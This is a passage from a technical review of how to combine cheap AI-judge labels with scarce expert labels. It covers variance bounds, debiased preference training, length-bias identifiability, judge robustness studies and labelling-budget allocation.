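If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a judge mislabels 100 of those 1,000 answers, the judge is most useful when it catches all 100 wrong answers and its only mistakes are rejecting 100 correct ones. It then accepts 800 answers, all of them correct, and rejects 200, half of them correct. Uncertainty about the rejected answers leaves 56% of the original variance, so even this judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by a factor of only 1.8.

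The general proof has a short version. Let g be the chance that an answer is correct given the judge's verdict. The variance that remains once the verdict is known is the average of g(1 − g), so

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[g(1-g)]}{b(1-b)}$$

If we guess "correct" with probability g, we are right a share 1 − 2E[g(1 − g)] of the time. Dorner and colleagues show that this share is at most b whenever the judge's own agreement is at most b. E[g(1 − g)] is then at least (1 − b)/2, so r² is at most 1 − 1/(2b). The largest possible saving is therefore a factor of 2b, which is always below two.

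The 5.3 in the table is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem's condition fails in that case. The model there is right half the time, and any judge better than chance agrees with the truth more often than that. If the model and the judge are each right 95% of the time, the saving is at most a factor of 1.9. The limit is higher for more accurate judges, and reaches a factor of four for a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model.

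This limit can also be much tighter. If the task has only two possible answers and the model is right wherever the judge is right, the saving is at most a factor of 1.125, because the judge marks all of the model's mistakes as correct. Without a correction, the judge would rank a set of such models in exactly the wrong order, because it marks each correct answer that differs from its own as a mistake.

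A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee any saving either. If 95% of answers are acceptable, a judge that rejects a random 5% agrees with the experts on about 90% of answers and has no average bias. But its verdicts are useless because they are uncorrelated with the experts'.

Dorner and colleagues used real verdicts from AI judges to calculate the largest factor by which AI labels could increase the effective sample size. They did this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons judged by experts. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor was below two except when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama-2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU it was often well below two. Using the judge's stated probabilities raised the factor a little, to slightly above two for one more model. Earlier studies that applied such corrections to language models rarely increased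 the effective sample size by more than half, and never doubled it.

One way past the limit is to use tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with a proof that a computer can verify, because the judge can then be far more accurate than the model. Another is to have experts label the items where their labels are most useful, since the theorem assumes random sampling. A third is to accept a biased estimate, which can have a lower total error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate together with two error rates for the judge, and keeps those error rates within ranges calculated from the expert labels. This lowered the expected squared error by up to about 9%. A version with separate error rates for different levels of the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, with the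 largest gains when expert labels were scarce. If the error falls in proportion to 1/n, a 30% reduction has the same effect as adding about 43% more expert labels.

### From evaluation to training

The factor-of-two theorem is about estimating a single number, such as a model's accuracy, but training also relies on averages. Each step averages the gradient of the loss over the preference pairs to find the direction in which small changes to the model reduce the loss fastest. The same correction can remove a judge's bias from that average.

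If developers show the two answers in random order, half the labels favour the first answer, so the labels are balanced and the theorem doesn't apply, but the table roughly does. At the start of DPO training, a pair's label decides only the sign of its contribution to the gradient. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the content of the pair, the correlation is again about 2a − 1, and a judge that agrees with experts on 80% of pairs reduces the number of expert labels needed by a factor of about 1.6. AI labels could be more valuable than this in training, because the proof covers only unbiased estimates. Developers can accept some bias in return for less noise, as they do with weighted pooling, and a pretrained model may correct some of the judge's mistakes by itself.

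Xia and colleagues, whose pooling experiments came up earlier, built the correction into the DPO loss ℓ:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{cheap}} \ell(\pi; f) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{expensive}} \big[\ell(\pi; y) - \ell(\pi; f)\big]$$

If a different model wrote the answers in the expert-labelled pairs, they also weight those pairs to make them representative of the rest.

The bracket is zero when the judge and the expert agree. When they disagree, it equals −m, where m is the margin by which the policy favours the expert's choice (β times the difference in log-ratios from the DPO formula). With an ordinary label, the gradient with respect to m shrinks towards zero as the policy comes to agree with the label, but with this term it stays the same size however large the margin becomes. A flexible policy could therefore keep lowering the loss indefinitely by memorising the n pairs. Xia and colleagues'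 proof rules this out by assuming that the scores are bounded and the set of possible policies is not too flexible.

Under these assumptions, the expected score of the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{d\,\nu}{n}}\right)$$

plus a term for errors in the weights. Here d is the VC dimension of the set of policies, and ν is the share of pairs on which the judge and the experts disagree. With ν = 0.2, the second term is as small as it would be with five times as many expert labels and no AI judge. But the bound leaves out constants, and the untuned correction of a simple average saves only a factor of 1.3 at that rate of disagreement. The bound also requires the starting model to give every answer a probability of at least ε. With so many possible answers, 1/ε is astronomically large and the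 bound can't predict performance.

The experiments are more informative. The table adds the corrected loss to the earlier comparison of pooled and fully correct labels, along with a new task, writing film reviews. As before, a fifth of the pairs have correct labels, and 40% of the AI labels are randomly flipped in every row but the last. The figures are win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks.

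| Task | Pooled labels | Corrected loss | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summarising forum posts | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered 77 to 92% of the gap when the mistakes were random, but only 60% when they came from a real AI judge of about the same accuracy.

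These gains are larger than the statistics of a simple average would predict. When cheap labels are right 60% of the time and there are four for each expert label, the untuned correction is only about as precise as using half the expert labels alone. By that estimate, training on the expert labels alone would have done better. The improvement over pooling may instead come from undoing the way random flips squeeze the scores. A policy trained on pooled labels learns these squeezed scores, so it moves less far from its starting point. A lower β might have given much of the same benefit as the correction.

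Their second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), estimates how often experts would prefer the policy's answers to the starting model's, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. It uses new answers the policy writes during training. Xia and colleagues prove that, when there are many more cheap labels than expensive ones, this estimate has the lowest possible variance in large samples. In summarisation, DIPO raised the win rate from 66% with pooled labels to 72%, and giving the expert labels extra weight raised it to 78%. The win rate was 85% when all the labels were correct.

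DIPO applies old expert labels to new answers by reweighting each labelled pair according to how likely the current policy is to generate it. The proof assumes that these weights stay within fixed limits, but they can become very large as the policy moves away from the model that generated the labelled answers. The algorithm clips extreme weights to keep training stable, but this brings back some of the bias that the method is meant to remove.

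### A test with image models

In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same corrected loss to image generators and, unlike Xia and colleagues, compared it with training on the human labels alone. They used 5,000 pairs of images, 1,250 labeled by people and 3,750 by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. PickScore, the measure in the table, comes from a reward model trained on human choices between images. SD1.5 and SDXL are two versions of Stable Diffusion.

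| Training labels | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human labels only | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| Human and AI labels pooled | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| Human and AI labels, corrected loss | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human labels | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Training with the corrected loss did about as well as training on four times as many human labels. It again matched full human labelling on a second dataset, but 5,000 human labels were hardly better than 1,250 there, so the comparison could not have shown much benefit.

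Pham and colleagues also replaced Qwen with CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, whose labels agreed with people's on only about 50% of pairs. If that reflects random guessing, CLIP's labels contain almost no information. With SDXL, the corrected loss then scored 22.57, no better than the human labels alone, as the theory predicts. But with SD1.5 it scored 21.90, almost the same as with Qwen's labels. Information from the AI labels can't easily explain that gain. The corrected loss also has a stronger effect on training for pairs where the human and the AI disagree, which may have helped on its own. When people label a quarter of the pairs, the loss uses a label of 4 instead of 1, or −3 instead of 0, for each such disagreement.

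Pham and colleagues found the expected effect when they used about 1,200 human labels and increased the number of AI-labelled pairs from 3,000 to 98,000. The score for pooled labels peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI-labelled pairs, then fell to 21.69 as the judge's mistakes outweighed the human labels. The score for the corrected loss stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. Beyond a certain number, more AI labels neither help nor harm a corrected estimate, because its remaining error comes from the small number of human labels.

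The theorem guarantees fast learning even when the AI labeller improves slowly as data grows. But its error bound includes the fourth power of the labeller's error. That term never shrinks for a fixed judge with a lasting bias, which is the most worrying case, so the theorem is of little help there.

### Bias that comparisons cannot reveal

Some developers try to remove a known bias without any expert labels. If a judge seems to favour long answers, they add a term for length to the Bradley-Terry model, estimate it from the judge's comparisons, and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the comparisons contain no information about this term. They model the chance that the judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b as

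$$\sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

where θ is an answer's quality, x its length, c the judge's bias towards length and κ its preference for whichever answer comes first. Adding δx to the quality of every answer and subtracting δ from c leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose a judge picks a long answer over a short one 73% of the time. The long answer may be 1 point better, or the two may be equally good and the judge may add a point for length. The judge's comparisons would be the same in both cases. (They do reveal κ, because the judge can see each pair in both orders.)

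More comparisons don't help to estimate c. In 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu and colleagues changed c over a wide range and readjusted the qualities each time. The fit to the data didn't change, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons. Standard software still reports an estimate of c because it assumes that quality is unrelated to length, and so treats any connection between length and winning as bias.

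In test sets built to make that assumption true, the correction worked well. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, it raised the share of the five best answers that ranked in the top five from 50% to 82%. But it made the ranking worse on SummEval, a collection of summaries with human quality scores, where longer summaries tended to be better. The share of the best summaries that the ranking found fell from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and length reached a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

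A few trusted labels can show whether to apply the correction. Xu and colleagues apply it only if the corrected ranking agrees with a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied the correction where length reflected quality. But where the correction would have helped, the rule applied it only 34% of the time with ten trusted comparisons and 59% with 40.

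Another solution is to write a short and a long version of the same content and have the judge compare them. Both versions have the same θ, so the judge's preference between them measures c directly. This requires no expert verdicts, but someone still has to decide that the extra words add nothing of value. The method can measure the effect of padding, but not whether a useful explanation deserves its extra points.

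Prediction-powered inference avoids the problem because it uses the expert labels to measure the judge's error directly, but it corrects only the average. If half the answers are short, the 8-point error in the medical example could come from a judge that is 20 points too strict with short answers and 4 points too lenient with long ones. Correcting the average error gives the right overall acceptance rate and leaves the preference for length in place. The developer could split the 200 expert labels evenly between the two groups and correct each separately, but 20 groups would leave only ten labels per group.

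### How patterned the mistakes are

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured how easily irrelevant features mislead judges. They added misleading cues to pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. For most of the 12 biases they tested, they rewrote both answers so that the worse one had the attractive feature, such as greater length, neater formatting or an invented citation. For others, they changed the order of the answers or told the judge that 90% of people preferred the worse one. They counted how often a judge that had been right became wrong.

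Across 18 judges, the cues overturned between 10% and 42% of correct verdicts. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times, so its mistakes followed the cues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, which suggests that much of its apparent bias was inconsistency. Its accuracy fell by about 2 points, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These rates overstate the harm on ordinary pairs because the answers were altered to mislead. All of these judges are also now old.

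Accuracy on ordinary pairs was a poor predictor of bias. Two reward models based on Llama 3.1 were both about 83% accurate, but the cues reversed 11% of one model's correct choices and 23% of the other's. Reward models were also more sensitive than prompted judges to statements of the writer's identity. In the worst case, adding a phrase such as "I am black" to the better answer reversed 55% of a reward model's correct choices.

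The fifteen judges that Xu and colleagues tested had biases that differed in both direction and size. GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time, although it penalised obvious padding. Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly preferred short answers, and correcting for length made its ranking a little worse. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed almost no preference and found all the best answers without a correction, though the test of Opus used only one set of 30 answers. A correction measured on one judge may therefore not suit another.

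Even a single judge's errors can change with its prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B four worked examples of how to grade answers to questions about videos, then had it grade 200 answers. When three of the four examples ended in "yes", it accepted 86% of the answers, while human graders accepted 56.5%. It wrongly accepted 66 and wrongly rejected 7. When three examples ended in "no", it accepted 58%, and its mistakes were split almost evenly between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. The result for "yes" rests on one set of examples, but the same set had a similar effect on a second collection of videos.

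A developer who changes the judge's prompt can measure its new error by rerunning it on answers that experts have already labelled, paying only for the judge's new labels. Changing the model that writes the answers costs more, because the judge's error may differ on the new answers and experts have to label a fresh sample to measure it.

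## How should a labelling budget be spent?

Suppose a developer has $1,000 to estimate what share of a chatbot's medical answers physicians would accept. A physician's verdict costs $4 and an AI judge's costs 4 cents. The developer could buy 250 physicians' verdicts, or slightly fewer plus a couple of thousand AI labels. Survey statisticians have a rule for this choice. They call the second option two-phase sampling, in which every item gets a cheap measurement and a random subset also gets an expensive one.

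### How many of each

Let N be the number of items with a cheap label, including the n that also have an expensive one. The variance of the tuned correction from the previous section then becomes

$$s^2\left(\frac{1-r^2}{n} + \frac{r^2}{N}\right)$$

where r is again the correlation between the two labels. The expert labels have to cover the part of the variation that the judge can't predict, and the cheap labels cover the rest. Let an expensive label cost $p_e$ and a cheap one $p_c$. Another dollar spent on expert labels lowers the variance by s²(1 − r²)/(n²p_e), and another dollar spent on cheap ones lowers it by s²r²/(N²p_c). At the best split these are equal, since otherwise moving a dollar from one to the other would help. Setting them equal gives

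$$\frac{n}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{1-r^2}{r^2}\cdot\frac{p_c}{p_e}}$$

With r = 0.7 and a price ratio of 100, about one item in ten should get an expert label. The developer would buy 2,232 AI labels for $89 and 228 physicians' verdicts for $911. Giving up 22 physicians' verdicts gets them an estimate as precise as 407 verdicts would give, so the budget goes 1.6 times as far. The general formula for this factor is

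$$\frac{1}{\left(\sqrt{1-r^2} + r\sqrt{p_c/p_e}\right)^2}$$

The table applies both formulas to balanced yes-or-no labels, for which r is twice the judge's accuracy minus one:

| Judge's accuracy | Share with expert label, price ratio 100 | Budget goes further by | Share with expert label, price ratio 1,000 | Budget goes further by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 23% | 1.1× | 7.2% | 1.2× |
| 80% | 13% | 1.4× | 4.2% | 1.5× |
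| 85% | 10% | 1.6× | 3.2% | 1.8× |
| 90% | 7.5% | 2.2× | 2.4% | 2.6× |
| 95% | 4.8% | 3.6× | 1.5% | 4.6× |

A more accurate judge is usually worth more than a cheaper one. Even a free judge with 85% accuracy would stretch the budget by a factor of only 1.96, less than a judge with 90% accuracy does at a hundredth of the expert's price. In the Japanese health study, Claude Opus 5.5 cost seven times as much per verdict as Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Gemini were right 85% of the time, Opus would be better value if it were right more than about 86.5% of the time. Labels from a judge with 60% accuracy are worth buying only if they cost less than about 1/98 as much as an expert's.

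The developer needs only a rough estimate of r. In the example, using half or twice the best ratio wastes about 4% of the budget. A pilot sample with both kinds of label gives a good enough estimate of r. If the developer draws that sample at random, its expert labels also count towards the final n.

### Dividing a training budget

The best ratio of cheap to expert labels in two-phase sampling is the same for a budget of $1,000 as for one of $1 million, because the expert labels correct the cheap ones. In an early experiment on dividing a training budget, however, Mallen and Belrose found that the best ratio changed completely as the budget grew. Their cheap labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and their student was Llama-3 8B. They set notional prices of $1 for a correct label and 10 cents for a cheap one. The student trained on cheap labels until it stopped improving on held-out cheap labels,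 then did the same with correct labels for other items. The held-out labels counted towards the budget.

Averaged over five tasks that tested science, common sense and reading, the results fell into three regimes. With $64 or less, the best plan was to buy only cheap labels. Between $256 and $512 it was to buy both, and from $1,024 upwards to buy only correct ones. The table averages over three of the tasks, and its second column applies to plain training:

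| Budget | Cheap labels as share of all labels | Plain training | With two examples in the prompt | With uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% | 87% |

The shares are fractions of the labels, not of the money. At a budget of $257, nine in ten labels were cheap, but they accounted for only about half the spending. At $1,025, cheap labels accounted for about 4% of it. Putting two labelled examples in the prompt during training helped at most budgets, by up to 5 points. Whether those examples were labelled correctly made little difference, probably because they mainly showed the model what kind of task it faced. With only $5, the best method was to skip training and put cheaply labelled examples in the prompt, which gave 58%.

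The weighted average described earlier reproduces much of this pattern. There, N cheap labels were worth d/(B + d/N) expensive ones. The Nth cheap label adds 1/(1 + NB/d)² of an expensive label, so it is worth buying for as long as that exceeds the ratio of the prices. The developer should therefore stop at

$$N = \frac{d}{B}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p_e}{p_c}} - 1\right)$$

With d/B = 200, as in the earlier example, and these prices, N is 432. A developer with less than $43 should buy only cheap labels. A developer with more should buy 432 cheap labels and spend the rest on correct ones. Cheap labels would then make up 67% of the total with a budget of $257, 31% with $1,025 and 10% with $4,097. In the experiment the share fell faster, from 90% to zero, perhaps because a network keeps little of what it learned earlier if it then trains on thousands of correct labels.

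When a better model with 4 billion parameters supplied the cheap labels, training on them alone worked well enough that mixing in correct labels helped less. Larger students needed fewer correct labels, so cheap labels stopped being worth buying at a lower budget. For GPT-4o-mini, Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which cheap labels helped, because OpenAI's service accepted no fewer than the ten correct labels mentioned earlier. They call this weak evidence, but it suggests that the budget for a strong model should go on a small number of very reliable labels.

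Two features of the experiment limit how widely that advice applies. The model that produced the cheap labels was trained on 8,000 correct ones, about twice as many as the largest budget in the table could buy, and their cost was not counted. The tasks also had yes-or-no answers and contained too many errors to measure accuracy above 99%, the range in which many safety requirements fall. Mallen and Belrose say that correct labels might matter more in that range, to settle edge cases, or less, if the model already has a clear representation of the task.

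### Which items to send to experts

Suppose an AI judge has labelled 10,000 pairs. It is wrong on 2% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half, or 16% overall. If experts relabel 5,000 pairs at random, the error rate falls to 8%. If they relabel the hard half instead, it falls to 1%.

If the aim is instead to measure the judge's average error, experts should label examples from both halves, with the number from each half proportional to the square root of its error rate. This puts 79% of their labels in the hard half. The developer must then give each label from the easy half more weight, because examples there were less likely to be selected. If the errors go equally in both directions, this method needs about a quarter fewer expert labels than choosing examples at random.

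Nobody knows in advance which items are hard, so uncertainty sampling uses the model's own confidence as a guide. In Mallen and Belrose's version, the student trains on the cheap labels, and experts then label the items to which it gives a probability closest to 50%. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a budget of $257, a difference no larger than the variation between runs, and had no effect at the other budgets. The experts also can't start labelling until the first stage of training has finished.

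Labelling the preference pair with the most uncertain score gap is not always the best use of the budget, because it may already be clear which answer is better. Suppose the data so far put the gap between two answers' scores between 1 and 5 points for one pair, and between −0.5 and 0.7 for another. Many methods would request a label for the first pair because its range is wider. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, request one for the second, because its better answer is still unknown. They divide the uncertainty about each gap by the size of the gap, and choose questions to make the largest of these ratios as small as possible. For reward models that are linear in known features, they prove that the main term in the number of labels needed is within a constant factor of the minimum, where the constant depends on how large the gaps can be. They also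 report better results than earlier methods on real preference data.

A labelling strategy that aims to get the order right in every pair needs many labels for near-ties. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two answers differ by 1 point, about 14 labels on that pair alone will usually show which is better. If they differ by 0.1 points, it takes about 1,500. A reward model needs fewer because it can use information from other pairs. Still, a developer who mainly wants to prevent dangerous answers may not care which of two nearly equal answers is better.

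Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for likely mistakes in the AI labels instead. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The researchers then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each pair's label. They keep the labels it strongly agrees with and automatically reverse those it strongly disagrees with. People label the pairs in between, starting with those where the disagreement is greatest. The reward model then trains again on the human labels and the AI labels it agreed with, and the process repeats.

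On dialogue and summary datasets, this method produced labels about as accurate as full human annotation, with people labelling only 6 to 7% of the pairs. Models trained with DPO on these labels did better than models trained on all the human labels.

This method handles random mistakes well, because they conflict with the pattern in the other labels, but a consistent bias is more dangerous. If the AI judge nearly always prefers long answers, the reward model will learn to do the same and agree strongly with the biased labels, so people never see them. The automatic reversals could also change the few labels in which the judge correctly chose the shorter answer. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a small sample of the labels with strong agreement, but the sample is under 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs out of 100,000. The people checking would notice a judge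 that was often wrong, but could miss one that was wrong on a few percent of pairs.

### Labels with a guarantee

A random sample of expert labels can put a limit on such hidden errors. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, let the developer choose an acceptable share of wrong labels ε and a small probability α of exceeding it. Their method then produces a labelled dataset with

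$$P\big(\text{share of wrong labels} \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

An AI model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score. Experts label a random sample. For each possible threshold u, the developer uses the sample to calculate an upper confidence limit on the share of the whole dataset that would be mislabelled if the AI's labels were kept wherever its uncertainty was u or less. The cut-off is the lowest threshold at which this limit exceeds the tolerated share, ε. Experts label every item whose uncertainty is at or above the cut-off, and the AI's labels are kept for the rest.

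Raising the threshold lets in more AI labels, so the true number of errors can only go up. Let u* be the first threshold at which the true share exceeds ε. The method fails only if it sets the cut-off above u*. That requires a calculated limit of ε or less at u*, where the true share is higher than ε. If the confidence limit is valid, this happens with probability at most α. This proof depends on a single threshold, so it needs no correction for trying thousands of them. It also makes no assumption about the AI model or the quality of its uncertainty scores.

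With 500 sampled items and α = 5%, the developer can be confident that the true share of wrong AI labels is below 5% only if at most 3.6% of the AI labels in the sample are wrong. Certifying a limit of 1% requires a sample of about 300 items with no errors among the AI labels that would be kept, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

Candès and colleagues tested the method with ε and α both at 5%. GPT-4o labelled the texts and an older image classifier labelled the photographs:

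| Task | Wrong if AI labels everything | Expert labels saved | Wrong with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 14% | 4.1% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28% | 4.6% |
| Spotting misinformation | 18.6% | 18% | 3.8% |
| Labelling photographs | 21.7% | 60% | 4.7% |

Across 1,000 runs of each experiment, only one run in twenty left more errors than the last column shows. A simpler rule sent experts every item for which the AI's reported uncertainty was at least 10%. On the misinformation task, this rule saved half the expert labels but left 7.1% of the labels wrong.

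The savings depend heavily on how well the AI's uncertainty scores identify its errors. On the misinformation task, experts had to label 82% of the items to bring the error down to 5%, because GPT-4o reported high confidence on many of the items it got wrong. With a perfect uncertainty score, they would have needed to label only 14%.

Using two AI models helped much more. On the news articles, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%, but sending each article to one or the other saved 42%. Candès and colleagues trained the router that makes this choice to minimise the number of items whose uncertainty is above the cut-off, since experts must label those items. Picking the more accurate model would not be enough, because a model that was always right but never confident would save no labels. They trained a new uncertainty score alongside the router,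 and both need a small extra set of expert labels.

The guarantee limits the number of wrong labels but not the kinds of errors. The remaining errors are ones the AI made confidently, and these are likely to follow a pattern. If most of the wrong 5% favour long answers, a reward model trained on the dataset may still learn some of that preference.

### Whose preferences to buy

When people disagree, the developer also has to choose whom to ask. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts with an AI model that predicts each person's preferences from a short profile. The model predicts some people's preferences less accurately than others', so training on its predictions would represent those people poorly.

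Their rule begins with the likely error in each prediction. Let p be the base model's probability that a person prefers the first of two answers, and μ the average probability from three stronger models. The expected squared error of the base model's prediction, if μ is right, is

$$e = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)\,p^2$$

If p is 0.5, e is 0.25 whatever the stronger models predict. If p is 0.9 but μ is only 0.4, e is 0.49. Uncertainty sampling would select the first case for labelling. This rule selects the second, where the base model is confident but probably wrong, so it can catch some mistakes that uncertainty sampling would miss.

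The rule then multiplies e by a weight for the person and, in the paper's main setting, divides it by (U + 0.5)⁶. U measures how accurate that person's labels are so far, up to a maximum of 1. If e and the weight are equal, a person with U = 0.75 gets about twice the priority of a person with U = 0.9. The developer can also double the weight of a chosen group, such as students in an educational product.

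Models trained with true labels for 20% of the comparisons and AI labels for the rest closed 75 to 86% of the gap in average prediction quality between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. Uncertainty sampling with the same priorities closed 40 to 49%. In a small test, 13 people ranked answers written for particular profiles. Answers from the model with true labels for the selected 20% had an average rank of 2.30, compared with 2.31 for the model with all true labels and 2.75 for the model with true labels for a random 20%. The model with all true labels still came first more often, in 38% of cases compared with 27% for the model with the selected 20%.

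The "true" preferences in the training experiments were synthetic, so they may be more consistent than those of real people. The unlabelled comparisons kept the predictions of the 4-billion-parameter base model, even though the three stronger models were available. Using their predictions as the cheap labels might have closed some of the gap without any human labels.

The choice of whom to favour had less effect on the final model than on the labels. Doubling the chosen group's weight and favouring poorly represented people raised the accuracy of the group's labels by about 4 points and lowered the average by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Ding and colleagues compared four sets of priorities in two collections, and after training none of their measures varied by more than 0.13 points. By contrast, choosing better questions gained at least 0.37 points over random selection or uncertainty sampling.

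### Answers or comparisons

An expert can write down the right answer or say which of two proposed answers is closer. Comparisons are quicker and often more reliable, but each carries less information.

Cao and Bayati (2024), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Alignment with Human Comparisons*, work out when it is better to buy comparisons. Suppose people estimate what percentage of a picture a shape covers, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If their errors average out, it takes about 112 estimates to be 95% sure of getting within 1 point. Suppose instead that they choose between two percentages, one on each side of the middle of the remaining range, and each choice rules out the half they reject. If they never make a mistake, six comparisons are enough. If they are right 80% of the time, it takes at least 20 or so, with questions repeated to guard against errors.

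The catch is that comparisons get harder as the options approach the truth. Cao and Bayati describe this with a number κ between 0 and 1. When κ = 0, people stay clearly better than chance however fine the distinction. When κ = 1, their advantage over chance shrinks in proportion to the remaining error. For a linear model with k relevant features and a target error of ε, the number of direct labels grows as σ²k/ε², where σ² is the variance of the labels. The number of comparisons grows as $k^{1+\kappa}/\varepsilon^{2\kappa}$, after a first stage that uses some direct labels to find the relevant features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, comparisons need fewer labels for small ε when

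$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k^{\kappa}} > \varepsilon^{2-2\kappa}$$

Comparisons are therefore a better choice when direct labels are noisy, and a worse one when many features are relevant. In simulations with ten relevant features, comparisons outperformed direct labels only when κ was below about 0.3 for σ = 1, and below 0.55 for σ = 2. For σ = 5, they did better at every value of κ tested.

Cao and Bayati also ran the picture task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for hiring people to do small online jobs. From 1,300 responses, they estimated κ at about 0.1 and the variance of direct estimates at 29. The paper gives σ as about 30, although a variance of 29 means a standard deviation of 5.4. With a σ of 5.4, and leaving out constants, comparisons are still better than direct estimates for any precision finer than about 6 points. But the method chooses each comparison based on the previous answers,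 whereas many preference datasets consist of pairs chosen in advance. The task also had a single number as its answer, unlike most judgements of a chatbot.

In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) let the developer buy both expert scores and expert comparisons. Two AI models each propose a score for every item at no cost. An expert can then say which score is closer to the truth for a low price, or give the true score for a higher one. The true score also settles the comparison. Their method, preference-calibrated active learning, uses a small initial labelled set to choose each item's probabilities of getting a true score, a comparison or neither. It chooses these probabilities to minimise the variance of the final estimate within the budget.

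Some of the labels need to be true scores. If two models rate a request's politeness at 6 and 8 and the expert prefers 8, the true score is above 7 but could be 7.5 or 10. If both models always score too low, the expert will keep choosing the higher score, and more comparisons won't show how far off the models are. Dong and colleagues prove that without a substantial share of true scores, the estimate isn't guaranteed to approach the right value, however much data the developer collects.

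Whether to add comparisons depends on what they reveal for their price. For a simple average, the two-phase formula gains a middle term:

$$s^2\left(\frac{1-q_2}{n_{\text{true}}} + \frac{q_2-q_1}{n_{\text{comp}}} + \frac{q_1}{N}\right)$$

Here q₁ is the share of the variation in true scores that the AI scores explain, q₂ is the share that the AI scores and a comparison explain together, and n_comp is the number of items with at least a comparison. If a comparison raises the explained share from 50% to 60%, buying comparisons helps only when a true score costs more than five times as much as a comparison. Even when a true score costs 20 times as much, buying comparisons lowers the total cost by only 6%. If a comparison raised the share to 80%, the saving at that price ratio would be 38%. Comparisons are most informative when the two AI models disagree widely and one of them is usually right.

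Dong and colleagues tested their method on online requests that people had rated for politeness, with scores from GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model. They report clearly better estimates than the simpler strategies. But they derived each comparison from the human ratings instead of asking people to compare requests, so the experiment did not include the mistakes people make when two options are close.

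### Buying labels to train a labeller

A developer with a very small budget may do best to train a judge on the expert labels and have it label the training data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, compared this with using the expert labels directly. They first trained Llama-2 7B on about 3,000 example conversations, or on the best of them, and had it write four answers to each of up to 16,800 new prompts. An OpenAI GPT model served as the expert and scored 1,700 answers. They trained a second copy of Llama-2 as the judge on 1,500 of these scores, used the other 200 to check it, and had it score the remaining answers. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a preference pair for DPO.

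The judge labelled about nine times as many pairs as the expert's scores could have supplied. Training on its labels raised the model's results by more than 1 point on a chat test and on one version of a knowledge test, while using the 1,700 expert scores directly raised them by less than 0.1. The value of the extra labels comes from the thousands of additional prompts and from what Llama-2 had already learned about good answers, since the labels contain no new verdicts from the expert. Chen and colleagues suggest that judging an answer is easier to learn than writing one.

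Which answers the expert scored also mattered. The judge learned more from scores of the model's own answers than from scores of the original example conversations, most of which were good and so gave it few bad answers to learn from. Choosing answers that differed as much as possible also tended to help. The method, k-centre selection, picks answers so that every unselected one is close to a selected one, as measured by the language model's internal representation. With 1,700 scores, a version that compared prompts raised the gain on the knowledge test from 1.0 to 1.3 points, although results varied by up to half a point between runs.

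More expert labels did not always produce a better model. With random selection, the model gained 1.4 points on the chat test with 1,200 expert scores, 1.2 with 1,700 and 0.9 with 4,800. These differences are within the variation between runs, but the other selection methods also did worse on that test with 4,800 scores than with 1,700. The judge's accuracy on held-out answers nevertheless kept rising. Chen and colleagues suspect that noise in a weaker judge's labels kept the model from fitting the judge's preferences too closely.

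## What happens when a model is trained against a stand-in for the real judge?

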